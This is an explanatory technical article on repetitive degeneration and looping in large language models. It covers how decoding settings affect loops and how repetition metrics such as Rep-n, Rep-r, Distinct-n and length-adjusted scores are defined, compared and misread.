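# Repetitive text degeneration in large language models: how it is measured and why it persists in larger models

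## What repetitive degeneration is and how it arises in generation

Repetitive degeneration occurs when a language model's text repeats itself far more than human writing of the same kind, and for no purpose. In the extreme case, called a loop, the model keeps producing the same passage. van Strien (2026), in *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop*, gives an example from OvisOCR2, a model that transcribes scanned pages. Given a blank page from an 1881 Russian entomology journal, it produced the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times, stopping only because it had reached its output limit of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three other models also wrongly produced that sentence when given a blank page, but they wrote it only once, so they did not loop. Looping is common among transcription models, and 19 of the 26 on the leaderboard that van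 Strien used got stuck on at least one of 2,165 pages.

### How a model produces text

A language model reads the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A decoding rule picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

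Everything the model has produced, including its repetitions, becomes input for what it produces next. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2019) found that the probability of a phrase rises each time the phrase is repeated.

The decoding rule strongly affects repetition. Suppose the text so far is "The whale lay stranded on the" and only five tokens could come next. The probabilities in the second column are invented, and the other columns give each token's chance of selection under four common rules.

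| Next token | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beach | 45% | 100% | 64.6% | 62.5% | 50% |
| coast | 27% | 0% | 23.2% | 37.5% | 30% |
| shore | 18% | 0% | 10.3% | 0% | 20% |
| sand | 7% | 0% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |
| moon | 3% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, with no random sampling. If that token continues a repetition at every step, the repetition never ends.

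Temperature controls how random the draw is. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared. The square for "beach" is 0.45² = 0.2025 and the five squares add up to 0.3136, so the probability of "beach" rises from 45% to 64.6%. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and higher values flatten them. As T falls toward 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

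Truncated sampling discards the least probable tokens and draws at random from the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the table, "beach" and "coast" have a combined probability of only 72%, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.8 also keeps "shore". Top-k with k = 2 discards "shore", though it is a good word, and would keep a bad word in a sentence with only one sensible continuation. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling to avoid these errors.

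These settings still matter for recent models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that every open reasoning model it tested looped at low temperature, and looped less as the temperature rose. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends keeping the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping. Some newer models no longer let users choose the temperature. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page says the model ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p, and Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists all three as deprecated. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores them too. Outside testers therefore cannot run these models with greedy decoding, which much of the older research on repetition used.

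### Kinds of model

Base models learn only to predict text. Instruction-tuned models get further training on pairs of instructions and responses, and reasoning models learn to write out long working before they answer. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested all three kinds on LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that they built to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The models they tested included Gemma-2-27B (base), Gemma-2-27B-it (instruction-tuned) and QwQ-32B (reasoning).

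Duan and colleagues found loops of cycling digits in all three groups of models, while loops of whole statements were common in reasoning models and rare in the others. A plausible reason is that reasoning models often go back, check and start again as they work, and they can repeat any of these steps.

The models just named are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them with any decoding rule. Duan and colleagues also tested proprietary models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, whose owners control how they can be run. In the main comparison, the researchers chose the settings for the open-weight models but ran the proprietary ones at their default settings. A difference in loop rates between the two groups may therefore come partly from the settings.

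### Forms of repetition

The simplest form of repetitive degeneration is the exact repetition of a word or phrase. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) show a model that begins a plausible list of the languages in a song, then repeats "Portuguese" until it reaches the length limit.

A model can also repeat the same entry in a list while continuing to number the list correctly. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked the smallest of four Gemma 4 models to name the 88 constellations. The first 47 entries were mostly right. Entries 48 to 88 were numbered correctly, but all read "Volans".

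In other cases a sentence pattern repeats and only the details change. In one continuation in Welleck and colleagues' paper, a basketball player is named to a first team on January 3, 2012, again on February 3 and again on February 5. Google's Gemini did something similar in the summer of 2025 after failing to fix a coding bug. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) quotes a run of sentences in which Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and the universe. PC Gamer (2025) reports that Gemini then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug". The output went from a pattern with one changing detail to a fixed phrase, as in an ordinary loop, though its words could be read as despair.

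Repetition is hardest to spot when a model's reasoning keeps restating one thought in new words. Pipis and colleagues gave OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, a competition problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeatedly rederived the fact that each word is a sorted pair. Later it began repeating a single statement and never stopped. Duan and colleagues found the same progression in a 14-billion-parameter model. They sorted its sentences into 200 clusters by the model's internal state at each one. The text was already cycling through the same few clusters in different wording before any sentence recurred word for word.

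A model can keep restating its reasoning without ending in exact repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues describe the largest Gemma 4 model in their study generating thousands of tokens about the title of one television episode, proposing it, expressing doubt about it and starting over. They call this "doom looping". Some of these runs settle into a fixed phrase. Others keep rephrasing until they reach the token limit, and a program that looks for identical strings will miss them.

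### Repetition that belongs in a text

People repeat themselves all the time, mostly for good reason. Names recur, songs have refrains, and sentences reuse the same small grammatical words. In the Wikipedia articles that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of words had already appeared in the preceding 128 words. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) includes a human-written passage about generals' overcoats that repeats "two rows" because the coats of two different ranks each had two rows of buttons. Some documents are repetitive by design. One of van Strien's checks, which flags text that compresses too well, wrongly flagged a 1907 bird index because of the lines of dots between its entries and page numbers.

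Suppressing all repetition therefore damages the output. Lazaridis and colleagues applied a strong repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens already used, to a Gemma 4 model writing Rust code. The code needed the command `writeln!` on line after line, but under the penalty the model switched to `writable!`, which does not exist. Repetition is degenerate only when it exceeds what that kind of text requires, so any measurement must include a comparison with human text of the same kind.

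Similar answers across separate conversations are a different phenomenon, a lack of variety between texts, and they fall outside the subject here.

### The first explanations

Holtzman and colleagues brought wide attention to the problem under the name "neural text degeneration". They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of 5,000 web documents for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a text as stuck if it ended in a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the texts were stuck. With beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations to find a more probable text overall, 28.94% were. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 reduced the rate to 0.36%, close to the 0.28% for the human originals.

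Even with top-k sampling at k = 40 and a temperature of 0.7, a common setting at the time, 8.86% of texts still got stuck in repetition. Sampling from the full distribution reduced this to 0.22% but produced gibberish, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together have a real chance of being picked.

Holtzman and colleagues found that a language model assigned higher probability to the dull text produced by greedy decoding than to human writing. They measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38 and greedy text 1.50, so people regularly write words to which the model assigns low probability. This ruled out the explanation that the search had failed to find better text with a higher probability. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the gap is a property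 of language itself, because speakers avoid stating the obvious and text made up entirely of predictable words therefore doesn't read like a person's.

On that account, the model's probabilities are usable, at least near the top, and the mistake is always choosing the most likely token. Welleck and colleagues argued instead that the training objective makes the probabilities themselves wrong. The standard objective, maximum likelihood, trains a model to give high probability to the token that came next in the training text. Welleck and colleagues saw two flaws in it. It depends little on which token ranks first, although greedy decoding always picks that token. It also scores one token at a time, always after human-written text, so the model isn't trained to continue its own output, where small errors accumulate.

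In one experiment, a model trained on Wikipedia articles continued 50-word openings for 100 words. With greedy decoding, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. When the model predicted real text one word at a time, its top prediction was a word from the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the words people had actually written. This second comparison is weaker evidence of a bias toward repetition than it seems, because even a perfect model's top guess would lean toward common words, which have usually appeared already.

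The better evidence is what happened when they changed the objective. Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for probability given to unwanted tokens:

loss = −log P(correct token) − α × Σ log(1 − P(unwanted token))

The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. In the first stage, the unwanted tokens are the words already in the context, except the correct next word. In the second, the model writes its own continuations, and the penalty falls on any token that belongs to a repeated sequence. The first stage cut repeated four-word sequences from 44.2% to 28.3%, and the second cut them to 5.8% after only 1,500 further updates. Decoding was greedy throughout, so the decoding method alone cannot explain the repetition. The final rate is still about ten times the human rate. A penalty on repetition would probably reduce it whatever the original cause, so the result does not show that maximum likelihood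 training is responsible. Li and colleagues later argued that this method and several rival ones all work by penalizing the repetitions in the training data.

### The question of scale

According to Pipis and colleagues, looping became less severe as models grew and instruction-tuning data improved, but severe looping returned with reasoning models. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from size. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that larger models were unlikely to solve the problem under the usual training objective, but they counted repetitions in a model of only one size. More recently, Pipis and colleagues find that larger models within a family loop less, while Duan and colleagues find no significant correlation between size and looping on LoopBench. Whether larger models stop repeating or only repeat less often is still unsettled.

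## Rep-n and Rep-r: definitions and a worked comparison

Most researchers measure how much a model repeats itself with one of two scores. Rep-n is the share of a text's n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that copy an earlier n-gram in the same text. Rep-r is the share of its tokens that lie in a repeated snippet. In one set of GPT-2 outputs, Rep-n with n = 4 was 33% and Rep-r was 73%, so a repetition figure means little unless the reader knows which formula produced it.

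### The two formulas

For a text of L tokens, Li and colleagues define

Rep-n = 1 − (number of distinct n-grams) / (L − n + 1)

The denominator is the total number of n-grams in the text. A text of 100 tokens has 99 pairs and 97 runs of four, because the last run of four starts at token 97. Rep-n is the fraction of these n-grams that have already appeared earlier in the text, so the first occurrence of an n-gram doesn't add to the score. The score is 0 when every n-gram is different.

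Rep-n is the same calculation as seq-rep-n, which Welleck and colleagues introduced and applied to the model's continuation without the prompt. Because the prompt is left out, a model that copies it word for word once scores 0 if the prompt has no repeated n-grams.

Li and colleagues take Rep-r from Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*. Writing xᵢ for the token at position i, the formula is

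Rep-r = (1/L) × the number of positions i where (xᵢ, xᵢ₊₁) = (xⱼ, xⱼ₊₁) for some j ≠ i, or (xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xₖ₋₁, xₖ) for some k ≠ i

In other words, a token counts if the pair it forms with either neighbor also occurs somewhere else in the text. Fu and colleagues wanted a score based on the length of the repeated passages, with no parameters to set, but the minimum snippet length of two tokens is a parameter. With a minimum of three, a recurring pair such as "of the" would no longer count.

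### One sentence counted by hand

If each word is a token, the sentence "the cat sat on the mat and the cat sat on the rug" has 13 tokens and therefore 12 pairs of adjacent tokens. Four of the pairs occur twice ("the cat", "cat sat", "sat on" and "on the"), which leaves 8 distinct pairs, so Rep-2 is 1 − 8/12 = 33.3%.

| Score | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rep-1 | 7 distinct words out of 13 | 46.2% |
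| Rep-2 | 8 distinct pairs out of 12 | 33.3% |
| Rep-3 | 8 distinct runs of three out of 11 | 27.3% |
| Rep-4 | 8 distinct runs of four out of 10 | 20.0% |
| Rep-5 | 8 distinct runs of five out of 9 | 11.1% |
| Rep-6 | 8 distinct runs of six out of 8 | 0% |
| Rep-r | 10 words in repeated pairs out of 13 | 76.9% |

The repeated snippet, "the cat sat on the", is five words long. It contains four 2-grams, three 3-grams, two 4-grams and one 5-gram, all of which count as surplus the second time it appears. In general, a snippet of m tokens that appears twice adds m − n + 1 surplus n-grams, or none if it is shorter than n. Raising n removes short repeats from the score and shrinks the contribution of long ones.

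Rep-r is much higher because it counts every word of both copies, leaving out only "mat", "and" and "rug". If it counted the second copy alone, the result would be 5/13, or 38.5%, which is close to Rep-2. Nearly all of the gap comes from including the first copy, and the rest from counting words instead of pairs. Rep-r gives the share of a text involved in repetition, while Rep-n gives roughly the share that is redundant. Both metrics score two copies the same whether they are adjacent or thousands of tokens apart.

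### Related measures

Distinct-n is the number of distinct n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams, so it equals 1 − Rep-n. The sentence about the cat has a Distinct-2 of 66.7%. Higher values mean more varied text, so a reader who mistakes one score for the other will rank models in reverse order.

Some researchers multiply several Distinct-n values together so that they need not choose a single n. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use

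repetition score = 1 − (Distinct-2 × Distinct-3 × Distinct-4)

The product in brackets is the diversity product. For the cat sentence it is 8/12 × 8/11 × 8/10 = 38.8%, which makes the repetition score 61.2%, nearly twice the Rep-2. Multiplying three fractions lowers the product quickly, so these scores run high and can't be compared directly with Rep-n. Eshra and colleagues class a response as degenerate at 0.99. This threshold is less extreme than it looks because, if the three Distinct values are equal, each needs to fall only to about 21.5%, which corresponds to a Rep-n of 78.5%. Ordinary responses still score far below the threshold. With prompts assembled from randomly chosen tokens, the median score was 0.289 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.119 for Qwen3-14B, two open-weight models.

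Rep-w, also from Fu and colleagues, does take distance into account. It is the share of tokens that already appeared among the w tokens just before them:

Rep-w = (1/L) × the number of positions t where xₜ occurs in the previous w tokens

Li and colleagues set w to 16. (The formula printed in both papers covers w + 1 tokens, one more than Fu and colleagues describe, so two programs may give slightly different scores.) In the cat sentence, a window of 16 includes every earlier word. Six of the 13 words have appeared before, so Rep-w equals Rep-1, 46.2%. With a window of 4, only the second, third and fourth "the" count as repeats, and the score drops to 23.1%.

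Fu and colleagues adapted Rep-w from a score that Welleck and colleagues used to compare a model's next-word predictions with human-written text. Rep-w applies the same idea to text the model generates. *Joint Repetition Suppression and Content Moderation of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) also reports a stricter version of Welleck and colleagues' score, which counts a repeated prediction only if it is wrong. For the paper's baseline model, 79.5% of predictions repeated one of the previous 128 tokens and 58.6% did so wrongly, so about a quarter of the repeated predictions were correct.

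Rep-w counts single words within a window, so it counts a good deal of ordinary grammar as repetition and can miss a long cycle. Fu and colleagues' results for greedy decoding are consistent with both effects. On English–German translation, Rep-w was the highest of their three scores, at 8.8%, against 5.1% for Rep-r and 3.3% for Rep-n. On open-ended text from a model trained on Wikipedia, it was the lowest, at 59.0%, against 91.7% for Rep-r and 73.3% for Rep-n. This is probably because translated sentences are short and repeat little except common words, while the open-ended text repeated whole phrases. The results tables give a single Rep-n score without the value of n, so the Rep-n figures can't be compared with another paper's Rep-2 or Rep-4.

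### From two copies to a loop

Suppose a model falls into a cycle of p different tokens and stays there for the whole of a text. However long the text becomes, it contains only p distinct n-grams, one starting at each point in the cycle. Once the text is long enough to include them all,

Rep-n = 1 − p / (L − n + 1)

A 1,000-token text that cycles through ten distinct tokens has a Rep-4 of 1 − 10/997, or 99.0%. Its Rep-1 is also 99.0%, so the value of n hardly matters in this case.

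The table shows a passage of 50 different tokens written out several times in a row. Rep-n and Rep-r differ most when there are few copies.

| Times written | Rep-4 | 1 − diversity product | Rep-r | Rep-w (w = 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 48.5% | 86.7% | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 96.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 79.8% | 99.2% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 99.99% | 100% | 0% |

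Rep-r reaches its maximum at the second copy, so it cannot distinguish a passage written twice from one written twenty times. Rep-4 keeps rising and is roughly 1 − 1/c for c copies. The score based on the diversity product exceeds Eshra and colleagues' threshold of 0.99 at the fifth copy. Rep-w stays at zero throughout because no token recurs within 16 places. Real passages reuse words such as "the", so their Rep-w would not be zero, but it could still understate repetition when the cycle is longer than the window.

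Rep-r is never lower than Rep-2, because every surplus pair begins with a token that Rep-r also counts. It is also always less than four times Rep-2, because each surplus pair brings in at most one first occurrence, and the two pairs cover at most four tokens. The ratio of Rep-r to Rep-2 helps distinguish types of repetition. It is near 4 for scattered pairs that each occur twice, near 2 for a long passage copied once, and near 1 for a loop.

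He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested how Rep-4 responds to loops by adding copies of the last four tokens to the end of human-written Wikipedia passages. Rep-4 rose from 0.7% to 16.5% with 10 copies, 28.7% with 20 and 37.8% with 30. The formula predicts this increase, because k copies of a four-token phrase add 4k − 3 four-token sequences that already appear in the text.

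He and colleagues also scored the same passages with measures built on language models, and several gave the damaged versions better scores. Perplexity under GPT-2 Large improved from 21.8 for the originals to 8.1 with 30 copies added, so a test that relied on perplexity alone would favor looping text. Counting n-grams is crude, but it isn't affected by a model's bias toward repetition.

### Which n to use

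At n = 1, Rep-n counts every reuse of "the". At n = 2, many repeats still come from grammar. Li and colleagues sorted 300 repeated 2-grams from human-written Wikipedia text and found that nearly half served a grammatical purpose, about a quarter were tied to the article's subject, and another quarter were stock expressions such as "pair of". By n = 4, most of the remaining repeats are copied phrasing.

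The choice of metric can reverse a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to turn bullet points into paragraphs, then retrained it with Welleck and colleagues' repetition penalties.

| Text | seq-rep-1 | seq-rep-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human paragraphs | 31.7% | 2.2% |
| Standard training | 66.7% | 50.6% |
| Penalty on repeated tokens | 58.5% | 39.4% |
| Further penalty on repeated sequences | 31.1% | 5.9% |

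The final model repeated four-word sequences 2.7 times as much as people do, even though it repeated single words slightly less. The four-word measure is the better guide because nearly a third of the words in human text are repeats anyway, so a single-word measure can miss a modest number of copied phrases.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) recommended the opposite in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*. They noted that Li and colleagues had not said which n works best, and built artificially repetitive texts to find out. From 1,000 answers in a chat dataset, they made 4,500 texts in which a group of one, two or five tokens begins to repeat somewhere between the start and the 140th token. They made another 1,000 texts by writing an entire answer five times. They tested n from 1 to 5 and found that n = 1 best separated repetitive text from normal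 text.

Their score is not Rep-n, although they credit it to Li and colleagues. If f is the number of times an n-gram occurs and a is a weight, it is

R = (sum of fᵃ over n-grams that occur more than once) / (sum of fᵃ over all distinct n-grams)

This includes the first copy as well as the extra ones. With a = 1 and n = 1, the cat sentence scores 10/13, or 76.9%, compared with a Rep-1 of 46.2%. Raising the weight to 2 increases the score to 90.3%.

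On the texts with one repeating token, the n = 1 version of this score stayed above 0.9 even when the repetition began at the 140th token. Part of that advantage probably comes from the normal opening of each text, where common words recur and raise the score at n = 1 but seldom at higher n. On the texts written five times, the gap between repetitive and original text was 0.95. Yao and colleagues rejected n = 2, 3 and 4 there because normal text scored too close to zero to be useful in their later analysis. That objection is reasonable for their purpose, which was to rank a model's answers on a scale and set a threshold of 0.4, based on human judgments. On three sets of questions, the unmodified models averaged between 0.15 and 0.37. When comparing a model with people, however, a human score near zero is useful because even a little degenerate repetition stands out.

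They also tried two alternatives to counting repeats. One, Self-BLEU, measures how many words the segments of a text share, and it moved by only about 0.1 whether or not a text was repetitive. The other was information entropy, which is high when a text spreads its use evenly over many different words and low when a few words dominate:

entropy score = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ N

Here pᵢ is the share of the text taken up by word i. Entropy also worked best at n = 1. It fell to about 0.6 on texts where one token repeated from the 140th position, and it fell by about 0.4 when an answer appeared five times.

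The entropy score depends on what N counts. If N is the number of distinct words, a text written five times scores the same as the original, because every word keeps the same share. The drop of 0.4 therefore implies that N is the total number of words. With that N, the cat sentence scores 0.71, and a 1,000-token text that cycles through the same ten tokens scores 0.33. If N were the number of distinct words, the 1,000-token text would score 1, the same as a text with no repetition. A published entropy score is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which N they used.

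### Words, tokens and averages

The values of Rep-n and Rep-r depend on whether one counts words or a particular model's tokens. Suppose a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) splits "okapi" into "ok" and "api". An article that uses the word twice then contains a repeated pair of tokens, even if no pair of neighboring words repeats. This raises both Rep-2 and Rep-r by an amount that depends on how the tokenizer splits rare words.

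Changing the tokenizer can also lower a score without changing the text. Fu and colleagues proposed a method that merges common pairs into single tokens, so that "involved in" becomes one token. Li and colleagues found that such merging significantly reduces the Rep-2 of human writing. For a fair comparison of two models with different vocabularies, both outputs have to be split the same way, most simply into words.

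The unit used in published figures is often unclear. He and colleagues cut their passages to at most 256 tokens, but their three scores for added copies fit passages of about 196 units, which suggests that they counted words. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, the same baseline model has a seq-rep-4 of 0.506 in one table and a "repeated 4-word phrase ratio" of 0.017 in another. The paper does not define the second measure, and readers could not tell from the names alone that the two should differ so much.

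Scoring a whole set of responses also requires choosing how to combine their scores. Li and colleagues calculate Rep-n for each text and take the average, which gives short and long answers the same weight. If 99 responses of 200 tokens each have a Rep-4 of 1%, and one response loops for 16,000 tokens with a Rep-4 of 99%, the average is 1.98%. A set of 100 slightly repetitive responses could produce the same average. Weighting each response by its length gives 44.8%. The unweighted average is closer to what a typical user would see, while the weighted average is closer to the share of computing time wasted on the loop.

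A third method is to pool all the responses before counting distinct n-grams. If two answers open with the same polite phrase, that phrase counts as repetition, so the score reflects both degeneration and a lack of variety between texts.

### Human and greedy text compared

Li and colleagues calculated Rep-2, Rep-3, Rep-4, Rep-w and Rep-r on the same texts. They trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each of three collections: Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles), FreeLaw (legal documents) and OpenWebText2 (web pages). Each model received the first 32 tokens of a passage that was not in its training data and generated 128 more with greedy decoding.

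| Text | Rep-2 | Rep-3 | Rep-4 | Rep-w | Rep-r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103, human | 3.56% | 0.84% | 0.28% | 10.64% | 5.82% |
| Wikitext-103, GPT-2 | 47.05% | 38.46% | 32.64% | 46.42% | 72.59% |
| FreeLaw, human | 2.77% | 0.89% | 0.50% | 10.61% | 8.10% |
| FreeLaw, GPT-2 | 51.74% | 46.19% | 42.22% | 39.22% | 73.06% |
| OpenWebText2, human | 4.53% | 1.39% | 0.61% | 12.41% | 13.09% |
| OpenWebText2, GPT-2 | 73.96% | 70.61% | 67.91% | 67.28% | 88.27% |

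The model scores far higher than the human writers on every measure, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. On Wikitext-103, the model's Rep-w is 4 times the human figure, its Rep-2 is 13 times and its Rep-4 is 117 times. In percentage points the order changes, and Rep-r has the widest gap, at 67 points. Because the choice of score can make the same model look slightly or extremely repetitive, a claim that one model repeats "ten times less" than another should name the score.

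The ratio of Rep-r to Rep-2 fits the earlier arithmetic in most rows. For GPT-2 it lies between 1.2 and 1.5, as expected for phrases that recur several times. For human writing it is 2.9 on both FreeLaw and OpenWebText2, which suggests short snippets that occur two or three times. The exception is human writing on Wikitext-103, where the ratio is only 1.6. A ratio below 2 requires pairs that recur often and overlap, and text with a Rep-4 of 0.28% contains very few such pairs. The Rep-r of 5.82% is therefore probably too low, unless Li and colleagues calculated the two scores on different passages. A ratio like that of the other two collections would put it at about 10%, still far below GPT-2's.

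The same arithmetic shows an error in a table elsewhere in the paper. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the table gives a Rep-2 of 54.26% and a Rep-r of 37.72%, which cannot both be correct. Swapping the Rep-r column with the neighboring Rep-w column, which gives 66.10%, makes the figures consistent, so the model's Rep-r is probably 66.10%.

Human ratings give little support to the size of these gaps. Fu and colleagues asked people to score 120 texts from each of several decoding methods for repetition, where 5 meant no repetition. Greedy text averaged 3.34 and nucleus-sampled text 3.38, although their Rep-r scores were 91.7% and 36.8%. The greedy sample printed in the paper consists almost entirely of the phrase "the 1st Battalion". Careful readers would probably rate such text as more than moderately repetitive, so the fault more likely lies with the rating exercise than with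 Rep-r.

Human baselines also vary from study to study. The share of repeated 4-grams (Rep-4) is 0.28% in Li and colleagues' Wikipedia text, about 0.5% in Welleck and colleagues', and 2.2% in Zhang and colleagues' paragraphs from public Word documents. He and colleagues report 0.7% in one test on Wikipedia passages and 1.9% in another. Even within Li and colleagues' paper, human Rep-2 for Wikitext-103 is 3.56% in the main comparison and 10.31% for 50,000 passages prepared as training examples, perhaps because longer texts score higher. A model with a Rep-4 of 2% would be close to the human score in Zhang and colleagues' study but about seven times the one in Li and colleagues'.

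## What the scores miss, and rules that detect loops

A longer text usually has a higher Rep-n than a shorter one, even when the writing is no more repetitive. Suppose a program draws words at random from a vocabulary of V words, all equally likely. One draw misses a particular word with probability 1 − 1/V, so L draws all miss it with probability (1 − 1/V)^L. The word therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/V)^L, and adding this up over the whole vocabulary gives

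expected number of distinct words = V × (1 − (1 − 1/V)^L)

The expected Rep-1 is one minus this number divided by L. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, it rises steeply:

| Words drawn | Expected distinct words | Expected Rep-1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 632 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 90.0% |

The program draws words the same way at every length, but fewer unused words remain as the text grows, so later draws are more likely to be repeats. A model that writes 1,000-word answers will therefore look more repetitive on Rep-1 than one that writes 100-word answers, even if it is no more prone to repetition.

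The effect is weaker for larger n because there are many more possible n-grams. The same vocabulary allows a million pairs, and 1,000 random words have an expected Rep-2 of only about 0.05%. Real writers reuse phrases, so their scores are higher, but at n = 4 careful prose repeats very little even over a whole book. According to *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), 98.9% of the four-word sequences in *The Education of Henry Adams* are distinct. That is a Rep-4 of 1.1%, within the range other researchers found for short human passages.

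The longest repeated passage also grows with the length of the text. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that this growth is logarithmic in random text and faster in natural language. In random text with the 1,000-word vocabulary, the longest repeat is about two words in a text of 1,000 words and about four in a text of a million. A rule that flagged any long passage occurring twice would therefore flag more human writing as documents got longer.

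### Correcting for length

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, point out that psychologists met this problem decades ago when they assessed children's speech by the ratio of distinct words to total words, which fell as a child said more. Liu and colleagues found the same effect in sets of 2,000 sentences, some taken from film subtitles and some generated from an artificial distribution. Distinct-1, which is one minus Rep-1, fell sharply in both as the sentences got longer. The artificial distribution was fixed, so length alone caused the fall there.

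Their corrected score, Expectation-Adjusted Distinct (EAD), divides the number of distinct words by the number that random drawing would produce:

EAD = N / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C))

N is the number of distinct words, C is the total number of words, and the denominator is the formula derived above. The random program scores about 1 at any length.

To test EAD, Liu and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate the diversity of responses from ten dialogue systems, in groups of 15. On a dataset of everyday conversations, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.67 for Distinct and 0.70 for EAD. On film subtitles, it was 0.56 for Distinct and 0.60 for EAD. These gains are small for a comparison of ten systems. The correction worked as intended for one pair of systems that both had a Distinct of 2.35%. Their responses averaged 9.9 and 8.7 words, and both EAD and the raters ranked the system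 with longer responses as more diverse.

EAD suits large pools of short responses much better than single texts. With the vocabulary of 30,522 tokens that Liu and colleagues used, 1,000 random tokens would include 984 distinct ones, so the correction changes the score of a 1,000-token response by less than 2%. Real text needs a much larger correction because it repeats a few common words instead of drawing evenly from the whole vocabulary. Liu and colleagues found that EAD still fell with length on Twitter posts, perhaps because the character limit pushes people to pack more into fewer words.

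Shaib and colleagues prefer to report length alongside the scores. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), they compared diversity scores on news summaries by six models and recommended reporting three that overlap little:

- The compression ratio is the size of all the outputs joined together, divided by their size after a standard program has compressed them. Higher values mean more repetition.
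- Self-repetition measures how often four-word sequences from one output turn up in the others.
- Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of each output overlaps with that of the others.

Shaib and colleagues warn that none of these scores is comparable between texts of different lengths. In their data, full news articles, averaging 452 words, had a compression ratio of 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles, averaging 76 words, had a ratio of 2.37. After they cut both to the same length, the ratios were almost identical, at 2.27.

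These recommendations are of limited use for finding loops. Self-repetition and Self-BLEU compare separate outputs, so neither score rises when one response repeats a phrase a thousand times and no other response contains it. The compression ratio does respond to loops, but a researcher has to compress each response separately to find which one looped. Loops run to the end of a response, and cutting texts to equal length removes repetition near the end, as Shaib and colleagues acknowledge.

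Scoring text in fixed-length windows avoids the length bias without discarding anything, because every score covers the same number of words. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026), which studies models that listen and speak at the same time, calculates Rep-4 over 32-word windows that advance 16 words at a time. It classes a window as repetitive if the score is 0.30 or above, and marks the start of repetition at the first of two consecutive repetitive windows.

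However, a 32-word window cannot detect a long cycle. It contains 29 four-word sequences, so a cycle of p different words has a Rep-4 of 1 − p/29, which reaches 0.30 only when p is 20 or less. A model that kept repeating a 40-word paragraph would score zero in every window.

### Format

Punctuation and layout can raise the scores as much as degeneration does. If a program counts commas as tokens, a list of 100 different one-word names separated by commas has 199 tokens. Only 101 of them are distinct, so Rep-1 is 49%. Rep-2 is zero because no pair of adjacent tokens repeats. If the program ignores punctuation, Rep-1 is also zero.

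Measuring repeated pairs instead of single tokens does not always solve the problem. Suppose a model extracts 50 records in the form "Name: Ada; Born: 1815.", each with a different name and year. Each record has eight tokens, including punctuation, and six of them are the same every time. Rep-2 is 48.9%, but rep-4 is zero because any four consecutive tokens include a name or a year.

Rep-4 can miss degenerate repetition. A small Gemma 4 model wrote a list of constellations in which entries 48 to 88 all read "Volans". If each number, period, name and line break is one token, these 41 entries have a Rep-2 of 49.1% and a Rep-4 of zero, because any four tokens in a row include a new number. The useful records have practically the same scores as this list, so only someone who knows what the task required can tell which is degenerate.

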